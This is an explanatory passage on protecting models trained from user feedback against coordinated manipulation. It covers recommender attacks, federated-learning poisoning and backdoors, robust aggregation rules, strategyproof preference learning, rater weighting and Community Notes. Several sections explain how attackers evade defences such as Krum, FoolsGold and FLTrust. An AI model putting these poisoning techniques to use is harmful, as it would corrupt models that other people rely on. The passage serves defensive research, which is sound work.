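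*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) simulates an organized group that tries to ruin this system. The group's members press "Not Interested" on the videos that the system considers safest. Only a very strict cutoff would remove those videos, so the system has to tighten the cutoff for everyone. It then filters out many videos that people would have liked and fills the gaps with ones they have already seen.

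The researchers used data from the video platform Kuaishou. By reporting only 1% of the videos they saw, about 40 users (1% of those whose feedback set the cutoff) lowered a standard measure of recommendation quality for everyone else by up to 20%. A few accounts can dominate a signal that other users rarely send, and ordinary users reported only about 0.002% of the videos they saw. If 1% of users report 1% of their videos, they add 0.01 percentage points to the average report rate, which is five times the ordinary rate.

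The 20% figure is a worst case, since the group would need to know the system's private predictions. In a test with 0.2% of users, each reporting 10% of their videos, quality fell by about 10% when the group had that knowledge and by only 2% when it chose videos by public like counts.

The group could not suppress a particular category of video, because the cutoff depends on how many videos people report, not which ones. Preference tuning lacks this protection because a thumbs-down counts against a particular answer, so a group can target a subject by rating down answers about it.

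De Toni and colleagues' remedy is to give each user a separate cutoff, so the group's reports affect only its own members' recommendations. In the simulation, this reduced repeated videos by about 99% and restored much of the lost quality. It also avoids judging who is honest. But people's reports no longer help anyone else, and a developer who trains one model for everybody cannot isolate users like this.

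### Attack or campaign?

De Toni and colleagues note that a few people who report many videos in good faith could tighten the shared cutoff just as an attack would. Coordination among honest people can look suspicious too. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) found that the "Not interested" button removed 88% of unwanted recommendations on average in tests with simulated users, but 44% of the people surveyed did not know the button existed. If a parents' group taught its members to use it, YouTube would see many accounts suddenly start doing the same unusual thing.

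Some campaigns do little harm to others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) studies users who deliberately boost content they think a platform is suppressing. ELLIS's *Applications of algorithmic collective action* describes research on groups that add a song to carefully chosen places in their playlists. Groups controlling less than 0.01% of the training data got the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as similar songs, while recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same. The same tactic would be a shilling attack if the accounts were fake.

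Review bombing, in which players flood a game with negative reviews to protest against a company's policies, is a harder case. The players may be real customers with a sincere complaint, but their ratings are poor evidence of whether the game is enjoyable. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risk of intentional manipulation, including coordinated activity, but platforms still have to decide which coordinated activity counts as manipulation.

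An AI developer may not need to judge users' motives if it can check the answer they are complaining about. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and 300 members of a patients' association mark the answer down in one evening at the association's request. A drug company could produce the same pattern by paying 300 people to mark down a correct answer that favours a rival's drug. Software that detects coordinated accounts would flag both groups, but a pharmacist could tell the developer which answer was wrong. The developer should correct the dangerous answer and keep the correct one, whether the complaints are sincere or paid for.

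That doesn't work for matters of taste, such as how formal a chatbot should be, because there is no correct answer to check against. The developer could still count each real person once, but should not treat the 300 as a random sample of users, since people who were happy with the chatbot had less reason to join the campaign. It could ask a random sample of other users the same question and weight the campaign's view according to their answers.

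## Can limits on each source's influence replace judgements about honesty?

A developer who can't tell an attack from an honest campaign can still limit how far any one source moves the model. Most research on this approach, robust aggregation, concerns federated learning, in which people's devices help to train a shared model without handing over their data. Google uses it to predict the next word on its phone keyboard, Gboard. Training proceeds in rounds:

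1. The server sends the current model to some of the devices.
2. Each device trains its copy on its owner's data.
3. The device sends back an update, which is the change in the model's parameters.
4. The server averages the updates, usually weighting each device by its number of training examples, and applies the result to the shared model.

Like a developer who trains on live feedback, the server has to rely on strangers. It also never sees their data, so a device can gain weight by inventing examples or copying the ones it has. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, show that an attacker may need only one or two fake devices. In their experiment, ten honest devices each held pictures of a different handwritten digit. When one fake device labelled 1s as 7s, the shared model misread 36% of 1s as 7s, and a second fake device raised this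 to 96%. The fakes had to outweigh only the one honest device that held the 1s, since the other nine had no examples of that digit.

A hostile device can send any numbers it likes as its update, whereas a hostile chatbot user can only give ratings, from which the developer calculates one. Some of the attacks below are therefore harder to carry out through live feedback.

### Limiting the size of an update

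Suppose each update is a single number. Nine sources send 1 and an attacker sends −100, so the average is (9 − 100)/10 = −9.1. The attacker can make the average equal any number U by sending 10U − 9. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that this works against any weighted average that gives the attacker a nonzero weight. ("Byzantine" is the computer science term for a source that may behave in any way.) If a reputation system cuts the attacker's weight, the attacker can send a larger number to compensate. Source weights therefore give little protection unless the server also limits the size of updates.

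Clipping sets such a limit. If ‖g‖ is the length of an update g (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and τ is the limit, then

clipped update = g · min(1, τ / ‖g‖)

With τ = 1, the attacker's −100 becomes −1 and the average is 0.8. Clipping keeps every user's update and shortens the large ones without changing their direction.

Other rules discard extreme values. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value sent by the sources. The trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. In the example, the median is 1, and so is the trimmed mean if the server removes one value from each end.

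Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, compares whole updates. Assuming at most f of n sources are bad, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The server uses only the update with the lowest score. In the example, each honest update has at least seven identical neighbours and scores zero, so Krum picks 1.

Krum uses only distances to near neighbours because two attackers could otherwise work together. Suppose eight honest sources send 1, one attacker sends −98 and another sends −10. The average of all ten is −10, so the second attacker's update has the smallest total squared distance to the rest. A rule that counted every distance would choose it, but Krum with f = 2 still picks 1. The proof that Krum works requires n > 2f + 2 and assumes that honest sources draw their data from the same distribution.

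### When honest sources disagree

That last assumption rarely holds for people. Suppose seven honest sources send 1 and three honest sources send −1, perhaps because the seven like formal answers and the three like casual ones. The average is 0.4, but the median is 1. Removing three values from each end leaves only 1s, and Krum with f = 3 also picks 1. The median, trimming and Krum all give the result they would give without the minority, whereas clipping at τ = 1 leaves the average at 0.4.

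No rule can get every such case right. If the three dissenters are attackers, the correct answer is 1, and if they are honest, it is 0.4. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any answer it gives will be wrong by at least 0.3 in one of the two cases. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a general version of this. For any training method, there are cases in which the model's loss exceeds the best possible by at least the order of

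δ · ζ² / μ

where δ is the share of bad sources, ζ² measures how much the honest sources' updates differ, and μ describes how steeply the loss curves around its lowest point.

More data does not reduce this error when honest people want different things, because the developer can learn each person's wishes perfectly and still not know whose wishes are genuine. By contrast, Yin and colleagues consider honest sources that all draw from the same distribution. With n sources and q examples from each, they show that the error in the parameters must be at least about δ/√q + 1/√(nq), and that the trimmed mean comes close to this bound under mild conditions. In that setting, four times as many examples per source would halve the error.

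Disagreement also lowers the number of bad sources that a system can withstand. If honest sources are alike, the limit is just under half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the differences between honest updates grow with the size of the average update, at a rate B. The share of bad sources must then stay below

1 / (2 + B²)

which is a third if B = 1 and a sixth if B = 2. Below that limit, the smallest achievable error is proportional to f / [n − (2 + B²) · f]. With 10 bad sources in 100, this fraction is 0.125 if B = 0 and 0.25 if B = 2.

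Karimireddy and colleagues measured the damage on handwritten digits. One experiment had no attackers, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, the digits were equally common, and five of the 25 devices copied one honest device's updates (a "mimic" attack). The table shows the percentage of digits that the final model recognized when devices held different data. "Pairing" means the server first averaged the updates in random pairs.

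| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with pairing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Krum | 90% | 93% | 37% | 53% |
| Median | 80% | 96% | 64% | 79% |
| Centred clipping | 99% | 99% | 92% | 93% |

With no attackers, using the median cut accuracy from 99% to 80%, because the model learned mainly the most common digits. A keyboard trained this way might learn standard spelling well and a minority dialect badly. Part of the problem comes from the rules themselves. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves an error bound for a version of Krum, but the bound grows with the differences between honest updates and doesn't fall to zero when there are no bad sources.

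Checking for false updates would not detect the mimic attack, because every update in it is genuine. The equivalent in live feedback would be a set of fake accounts that repeat one real user's opinions.

Pairing helps because it mixes minority and majority views before the rule is applied. In the example of seven 1s and three −1s, the median of the five pair averages is 0 two-thirds of the time and 1 otherwise. Over many rounds, these medians average 0.33, close to the true mean of 0.4. But a bad source corrupts its whole pair's average, so pairing can double the share of bad inputs.

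Centred clipping did best of the robust rules. It starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each source can move the estimate from that guess. But the developer has to choose the limit, and the right choice depends on how much honest sources differ.

Karimireddy and colleagues also found an exception to their bound. If one model can satisfy every honest source at once, the updates from those sources become more alike as training goes on, and attackers stand out. A large language model can often satisfy people who ask about different subjects, but not people who want opposite answers to the same question.

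### Comparing updates with each other, or with trusted data

Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold to detect fake accounts without knowing how many there are. It relies on fakes with a shared goal sending more similar updates than honest devices do. FoolsGold adds up each device's past updates and measures the cosine similarity of every pair of totals, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A device's weight is roughly 1 minus its similarity to its closest match. The method then pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, with an adjustment to protect honest devices that resemble a fake.

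FoolsGold withstood an attack by 990 fake devices on a system with ten honest ones. It did worst against a lone attacker, who has no accomplice sending similar updates, and in one such test it wrongly penalized an honest device. Two fake devices can also disguise their similarity by adding random noise to one update and subtracting the same noise from the other. The updates then look different, but the noise cancels when the server adds them together.

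FoolsGold's main assumption would be less likely to hold for live feedback, since a thousand people who complain about the same fault should produce similar updates. When Fung and colleagues tested honest devices that held the same mix of data, the attacks still succeeded less than 1% of the time. But those devices trained on different random samples of images, and complaints about a single fault could be much more alike than those samples.

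FLTrust gives the server something to compare updates with. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the developer collect a small, clean dataset and train on it in every round, which produces a trusted update g₀. Each device's update gᵢ then receives a trust score

sᵢ = max(0, cosine similarity of gᵢ and g₀)

The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights. An update that points away from g₀ therefore has no effect on the average.

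With fewer than 100 trusted examples, FLTrust withstood attacks in which 40% to 60% of devices were malicious. On one set of handwritten digits, its error rate was 4% when 60% of devices colluded in an attack designed to defeat it. Plain averaging had the same error rate with no attack. Krum's error rate rose from 10% to 90% under an attack designed to defeat it.

These results are impressive, but they depend on the trusted data being similar to everyone else's. In the seven-against-three example, FLTrust would exclude the three if the developer's own data gave an update of 1, and the seven if it gave −1. FLTrust removes the need to judge each source, but only by using the developer's dataset to settle the disagreement.

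A correction's weight also depends on whether the dataset covers its subject. If the dataset contains nothing about a certain drug, a pharmacist's correction about that drug could be nearly at right angles to g₀ and receive almost no weight. An attacker could avoid a low weight by attaching a falsehood to ordinary feedback. Suppose an update has a part of length 1 in the trusted direction and a false part of length 0.5 at right angles to it. Its trust score is 1/√1.25, or 0.89, so it keeps most of its influence. Cao, Fang and colleagues' specially designed attacks tried to make the model worse in general, which is easier to notice than a single falsehood. FLTrust also resisted an existing backdoor attack, but that attack relied on very large updates, which rescaling shrinks.

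### Laboratory attacks and real systems

Researchers keep finding attacks that beat these rules. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, built because most defences had been tested against only a few attacks, under differing conditions. Krum and the median can stop crude attacks, such as random noise, but later attacks imitate ordinary updates. A Little Is Enough, for example, estimates the average and spread of honest updates, then sends values slightly to one side of the average, well within the normal range.

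Attackers can exploit disagreement among honest sources. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest sources send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though that value came from an honest source.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that such experiments exaggerate the danger. Earlier studies typically used 50 to 100 devices and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones. The paper puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% of devices for an attacker who only feeds them false data, and 0.01% for one who must break into them to alter their updates.

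Under these conditions, simple defences were enough. Even with 1% of devices compromised, attacks mostly reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when systems used clipping, the trimmed mean or a variant of Krum. Limiting how many examples each device could contribute also worked well against false data. Clipping did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack, while the original Krum cut it from 86.6% to 46.9% on an image task.

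Part of the protection comes from chance, because a malicious device is rarely picked. In the study's handwriting test, the server picked 50 of 34,000 devices in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of devices are malicious, each round has about a 0.5% chance of including one, so only two or three of the 500 rounds would be expected to include any.

The case for plain averaging with no defence is weaker than Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest. They judge an attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches at any point in training, so a model that an attack ruined late in training could still look accurate. That measure is reasonable if the developer tests each version and can go back to an earlier one, as Cursor could. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. With 0.01% of devices sending malicious updates, accuracy on the handwriting task falls by 10 points according to the introduction and by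 about 2 according to the results section.

The study covers only attacks that try to make the model worse at everything, which is a more serious limitation for live feedback. According to its appendix, simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite the best defences. The study also assumes that the company has already dealt with fake accounts. On a service with a million users, 0.1% is 1,000 people, more than enough for the attacks by Hillel and colleagues. Researchers have also adapted later attacks to realistic conditions. *BadSampler* (2024), for example, keeps its experiments within the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend.

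### Language models and encrypted updates

Federated learning of language models usually changes only a small part of the model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), devices keep the original parameters fixed and train pairs of small matrices. The product of each pair is added to one of the model's large matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a pair of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

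That makes updates easier to send and compare, but a whole model can still have millions of trainable parameters, which matters for rules that treat each parameter separately, such as the median and trimmed mean. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of these two rules is √d times that of the best rules, where d is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000, although the gap is smaller if the updates are not too skewed.

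Researchers were still proposing new defences for language models in 2026. *ProtegoFed* (2026) addresses poisoned examples scattered through many clients' data and is designed to avoid wasting the clean ones. This is closer to live feedback than a simple division into good and bad devices, because one account can hold both poisoned and clean examples. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (October 2026) still divides participants into good and bad, and studies malicious ones who manipulate the LoRA matrices they share.

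Privacy measures can rule out most of these defences. An update may reveal something about the data behind it, so some systems use secure aggregation, which encrypts updates so that the server learns only their sum. The server then can't find a median, compare two devices or calculate a trust score. Fung and colleagues had to assume that secure aggregation was off. Devices could clip their own updates before encrypting them, but a malicious device would skip this step unless the server could check.

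A chatbot company normally stores ratings on its own servers, so it can inspect them. But it would face a similar conflict if it removed account identifiers to protect users' privacy, because it could no longer count how many ratings came from each person.

### Users who exaggerate

Limits on influence can also discourage strategic feedback from people who mean no harm. Suppose four users want answers of 100 words and a fifth wants 200. If the developer averages the lengths they request, the answers will have 120 words, but the fifth user can raise that to 200 by asking for 600. If the developer uses the median, the answers will have 100 words whatever the fifth user requests, so exaggerating achieves nothing.

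A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result for themselves by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The rater does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about, which gives that rater extra influence over the features people do care about.

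Removing the incentive entirely would greatly lower the total satisfaction that a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on Gibbard and Satterthwaite's voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. That person may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may be ones that nobody likes. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, or 1% with 100 raters.

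Their compromise, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, accepts a small incentive to misreport. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the value that makes the observed choices most probable.)

1. Estimate from each rater's choices how much that person values each feature of an answer, such as formality, and calculate a margin of error.
2. Take the median across raters for each feature, allowing every estimate to vary within its margin.
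3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

The most a rater can gain by misreporting is then roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is now the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Four times as many comparisons would halve the possible gain.

The method relies on the strong assumptions that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust every feature independently. Real features often conflict. For example, an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. The method also has raters judge a fixed set of comparisons, while chatbot users choose their own questions.

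The amount of data is an even bigger obstacle. The guarantee says that the group's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

With 1,000 raters and ten features, the second term is still 1 after each rater has made ten million comparisons. The method might do better in practice than this bound suggests, but so far only proofs support it.

The first term depends on the median approaching the average as more people take part, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose seven of every ten users prefer formal answers with a strength of 0.1, and the other three prefer casual ones with a strength of 1. Casual answers would give more total satisfaction, because 3 × 1 is more than 7 × 0.1. But the median user prefers formal answers, and adding more people in the same proportions won't change that. The median prevents exaggeration by limiting the effect of strong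 preferences, including sincere ones.

### Caps for live feedback

Clipping is the easiest of these ideas to apply to live feedback, and it keeps minority opinions in the average. The developer should clip each user's total contribution, because a limit on each rating would not stop someone from gaining influence by giving 500 ratings. The developer should also set a separate limit for each subject. Otherwise someone could use their whole limit on one obscure subject, where few honest ratings would oppose theirs. If g is the sum of one user's updates on one subject, the developer can apply the clipping formula to g before adding it to everyone else's.

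The limit has to last longer than one round of training. If the allowance reset each round, a patient attacker could use it about 1,750 times a year in a training loop as fast as Cursor's. The attacker would also get a new allowance with each fake account.

The median works poorly because most users have nothing to contribute on most subjects. Suppose 1,000 people give feedback and three of them, all pharmacists, correct a dangerous dose. For a parameter that affects only that answer, the other 997 updates are zero, so the median is zero and the correction is lost. A lone attacker's falsehood about the drug would be lost too, but the model would never learn anything that only a few people know. The developer could take the median among only the people who rated answers about that drug, but then an attacker would need just four accounts to outvote the three pharmacists.

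A cap on each account's influence cannot stop a group of accounts that each do something small and ordinary. If 200 accounts each upvote one program that works but lacks a security check, every update is normal in size and no account exceeds its allowance. A cap low enough to block them would also block an honest user's single rating. Someone has to examine the upvoted programs to catch this attack.

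## Whose views are lost when trust is weighted, and can that be repaired?

A system that scores people by how often they agree with the majority can silence honest people, even on questions where they agree with everyone else. Suppose 100 raters answer yes-or-no questions. Seventy hold one view and thirty hold another, and the two views conflict on half of the questions. Everyone answers honestly, but each person makes mistakes on 10% of questions, for example by misreading them.

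A method that takes the majority view as the truth, as Dawid–Skene usually would here, scores the seventy as 90% accurate. It scores the thirty as 90% accurate where the two views agree and 10% where they conflict, which averages 50% because the views conflict on half of the questions. Weighting votes by the raters' log-odds of being right gives each of the seventy a weight of 2.20 and each of the thirty a weight of zero. The thirty's votes then have no effect on any question, including the half where they are as accurate as the seventy. If the views conflict on more than half of the questions, the thirty's votes count against the answers they chose.

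| Questions on which the views conflict | Score of the thirty | Weight of each of their votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |

The effect on training data is largest when only a few people rate each question. If three of the 100 rate each disputed question, at least two of them will hold the minority view about 21% of the time. A simple majority vote would record the minority's answer in those cases, and a model could learn from this that people disagree. When the minority's votes have no weight, one rater from the majority outvotes two from the minority, and nearly all signs of the disagreement disappear.

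### How much real raters differ

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which demographically and politically diverse people judged how toxic posts were. The posts included anti-Black language, vulgarity and the African American English dialect. Conservatives, and people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic than other participants did, and African American English as more toxic. The researchers also found that a popular toxicity detector's ratings reflected only some of these outlooks.

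A company that scored these raters by how much they agreed with one another would give more influence to whichever outlook was more common among them. This would also affect people other than the raters, since a filter that treats a dialect as toxic hides its speakers' posts.

People's preferences about chatbots also vary. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collects the scores that 1,500 people gave to language models' answers in 8,011 conversations, and links each score to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. According to the summary in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), people's rankings of the models depended on the individual, the context and the group they belonged to, and average scores hid the preferences of minority groups.

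PRISM is more diverse than most such datasets, but it includes few people from most countries. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the United Kingdom and the United States each supplied a representative sample of 300 people, and 33 smaller studies covered the rest of the world. Those smaller studies averaged about 27 people each. All the participants spoke English, so the dataset may understate how much people differ around the world.

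Robust aggregation can cause similar losses without scoring anyone. In experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues, models trained with median aggregation learned mainly the most common digits.

### Equal weights do not give everyone an equal say

Counting all feedback equally would avoid penalizing dissenters, but the people who give feedback are not a random sample of users, partly because of how feedback forms are designed. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The others almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail.

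Few users give feedback even when they can. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%). Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the developers rated nothing. That share may be higher among all users, because the sample left out anyone who had made ten or fewer requests.

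Implicit feedback reaches more people than ratings do. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect emotion in the developers' messages and found a signal in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had ratings. But about seven-eighths of these signals were negative, and the model's labels matched human judgement in only 75% of the cases checked. The method also gives more influence to people who express their feelings to a chatbot.

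*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that people who click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button are a self-selected group. They may also be more likely to rate answers that were notably good or bad, so a developer learns less about ordinary ones.

A few very active people can then dominate. The best data come from Community Notes, where users of X (formerly Twitter) write notes adding context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people. About 20% of raters gave 80% of the ratings. The researchers also inferred people's political leanings from how they rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. The most active tenth of raters split more clearly into two camps than less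 active raters did.

A developer can partly correct such imbalances by giving each group a weight equal to its share of users divided by its share of feedback. Suppose a minority makes up 30% of users but gives 10% of the feedback. Each of its ratings gets a weight of 30/10, or 3, and each of the other ratings gets 70/90, or about 0.78. This restores the balance between the groups, but the result is noisier because it depends heavily on a few people. By a standard formula, 1,000 ratings weighted this way are about as precise as 690 equally weighted ones.

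The correction also assumes that the minority's silent members agree with those who give feedback. And it rewards lying about group membership, since an account that claims to belong to the minority gets 3.9 times the weight of one that doesn't.

The developer also has to know who belongs to which group. Frik and colleagues suggest collecting demographic information to control for sample bias. Most of the 13 eBay users in their tests were not very concerned about sending their user ID with their feedback, though a few doubted that a switch to withhold it would work. People may feel differently about revealing their ethnicity or politics to a chatbot company.

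### Comparing people with their own group

If a developer knows which group each person belongs to, it can score each person against others in the same group. In the seventy–thirty example, the thirty would then score 90%, the same as the seventy, and everyone's votes would have the same weight. A careless member of the minority would still get a low score, because they would disagree with both groups.

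This repairs the scores, but the seventy would still win every vote on the disputed questions. One alternative is to train a separate model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this by country, using PRISM, and tests whether each country's reward model ranks answers to survey questions as people in that country do. But the training comparisons came from only seven countries, and smaller groups would have even less data.

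Nationality is also a crude guide to people's views. In the toxicity studies, ratings correlated with raters' beliefs as well as their identity, but few companies could ask users whether they hold racist beliefs.

Small groups are easy to outnumber with fake accounts. An attacker needs 71 to outnumber the seventy, but only 31 to outnumber the thirty. If the fake accounts claim to belong to the minority and agree with each other, the method will score them as reliable and the real minority as unreliable. Requiring proof of membership would make this harder, but it would mean collecting more personal data, and some groups have no documents that prove membership.

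### Scoring people only on facts

A developer could avoid asking about groups by scoring people only on questions with checkable answers. Suppose the half of the example's questions on which views conflict are matters of taste, and the other half are factual. All 100 raters would score 90% on the factual questions, so the thirty would keep their 30% of the vote on matters of taste.

The developer would have to pay for the checking and decide which questions are factual, and that decision can be controversial. Whether a post is toxic, for instance, depends partly on what "toxic" means and partly on whom the post hurts. A user's accuracy on factual questions may also be a poor guide to their judgement on other kinds of questions. Someone who knows little about chemistry may be the best judge of whether a joke in their own dialect is an insult.

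As with other reputation scores, an attacker can earn full weight honestly, here on the factual questions, and then lie about everything else.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, have the developer choose whose judgement counts. Their method works like this:

1. Collect labels from people whose relevant characteristics are known.
2. Decide how many seats on a jury go to people with each set of characteristics.
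3. Train a model to predict how each individual would label a new example.
4. Repeatedly draw jurors at random to fill the seats, and predict each juror's decision.
5. Average the decisions within each jury, and take the median of those averages.

Suppose a jury that decides whether posts are toxic has 12 seats, four of them for the minority. If only the minority considers a post toxic, about a third of each jury will vote that way. A developer who removes posts when at least half the jury votes toxic will keep this one and every other post on which the groups split the same way. With seven minority seats, the developer would remove them all. The method makes the developer choose the balance between groups openly, although it does not find a neutral answer. In a majority vote, that balance depends on who happened to sign up.

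The jurors' votes are predictions, which will tend to be least accurate for people who have labelled few examples. The method also needs personal data to fill the seats. If 30 fake accounts join 30 real members of the minority, half of the jurors drawn for the minority's four seats will be fake. But even a million fake accounts could not win more than those four seats, so fixing the number of seats for each group limits the damage attackers can do by taking over a group.

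### How Community Notes looks for agreement between opponents

Community Notes is designed to protect both sides without asking people who they are. Twitter (now X) launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. To join, people need a verified phone number, an account at least six months old and no recent rule violations. They rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other support it.

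An earlier version recommended notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. As Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, note, researchers had identified that rule as vulnerable to coordinated abuse. Large groups may also support a misleading note that fits their beliefs. The new algorithm therefore tries to separate a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

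r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

where

- μ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful;
- iᵤ is user u's leniency, meaning how much more often than average that person calls notes helpful;
- iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms;
- fᵤ is the user's viewpoint, a positive or negative number;
- fₙ is the note's slant on the same scale, so that fᵤ · fₙ is positive if the two match and negative if they are opposed.

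The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone. It gives similar viewpoints to people who rate the same notes in similar ways, and nobody has to label the sides. It looks for the values that minimize

Σ (rᵤₙ − r̂ᵤₙ)² + λᵢ · (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + λ_f · (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

where rᵤₙ is the actual rating. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the penalties as λᵢ = 0.15 and λ_f = 0.03. The basic rule publishes a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

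As an invented example, suppose μ is 0.2, everyone's leniency is zero, and the two sides have viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5. If 90 people on one side rate a note helpful and ten on the other rate it not helpful, the note would pass the old 84% rule. Without the penalties, the model fits these ratings exactly with iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 1, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The note fails both tests. If 80% of each side finds another note helpful, iₙ is 0.6 and fₙ is 0, so that note passes, although it would have failed the old rule.

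The penalties matter when only one side has rated a note. If everyone with a viewpoint of +0.5 rates it helpful, the model can fit those ratings with any mix of helpfulness (iₙ) and slant (fₙ) that satisfies iₙ + 0.5 · fₙ = 0.8. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on slant, the solution with the smallest total penalty is about iₙ = 0.36 and fₙ = 0.89, and X does not publish the note. With equal penalties, iₙ would be 0.64 and fₙ 0.32, and one side could get notes published by itself.

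In the seventy–thirty example, neither group, whatever its size, could publish a note that the other firmly opposed. Other companies have adopted the idea. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree on a note before Meta publishes it.

### How raters gain and lose influence

However, raters do not all count equally. In 2022, Twitter announced that new contributors would start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and could write notes once it reached five. The score rises when their ratings match a note's final status and falls when they do not. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that writers lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their latest five end up as "Not Helpful".

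A separate score determines whose ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives it as

(s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of a person's eligible ratings, and s is how many of those matched the note's final status. The penalty h is the number of notes the person rated helpful that other raters overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. A rating is eligible only if the note eventually got a status of helpful or not helpful and the person rated it before that status was known, which stops people from raising their scores by copying past results.

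The algorithm scores all the notes, then scores them again counting only people with at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66. Someone who matched the outcome on 15 of 20 eligible ratings has a score of 0.75 and is included. If that person also rated one abusive note helpful, their score falls to 0.25 and they are excluded from the second round. Writers whose notes do badly can also lose their influence as raters.

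This again tests agreement with the outcome, but the bridging rule softens the effect. If notes that divide the two groups never get a status, they don't affect anyone's score. The thirty are then judged only on the notes where both groups agree, and they score 0.9. But suppose there are 50 agreed notes and 50 disputed ones. Once 22 of the disputed notes are settled in the majority's favour, the thirty fall below 0.66. The algorithm then ignores their ratings even as a source of opposition, which could make it easier for the majority's notes to pass.

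### Do minority raters start to conform?

Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after Twitter introduced Rating Impact in September 2022, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active both before and after October 1, the correlation between their ratings and how closely their viewpoints matched the notes' (fᵤ · fₙ) fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

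The researchers suggest that people were protecting their scores. In their model, someone's rating is

ρ · (own opinion) + (1 − ρ) · (expected outcome)

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and is lower for more controversial notes. If a person would privately give a note 0.2 but expects it to end up at 0.9, and ρ is 0.6, the rating is 0.48. The platform then sees less disagreement than really exists, and so do later raters who try to guess the outcome.

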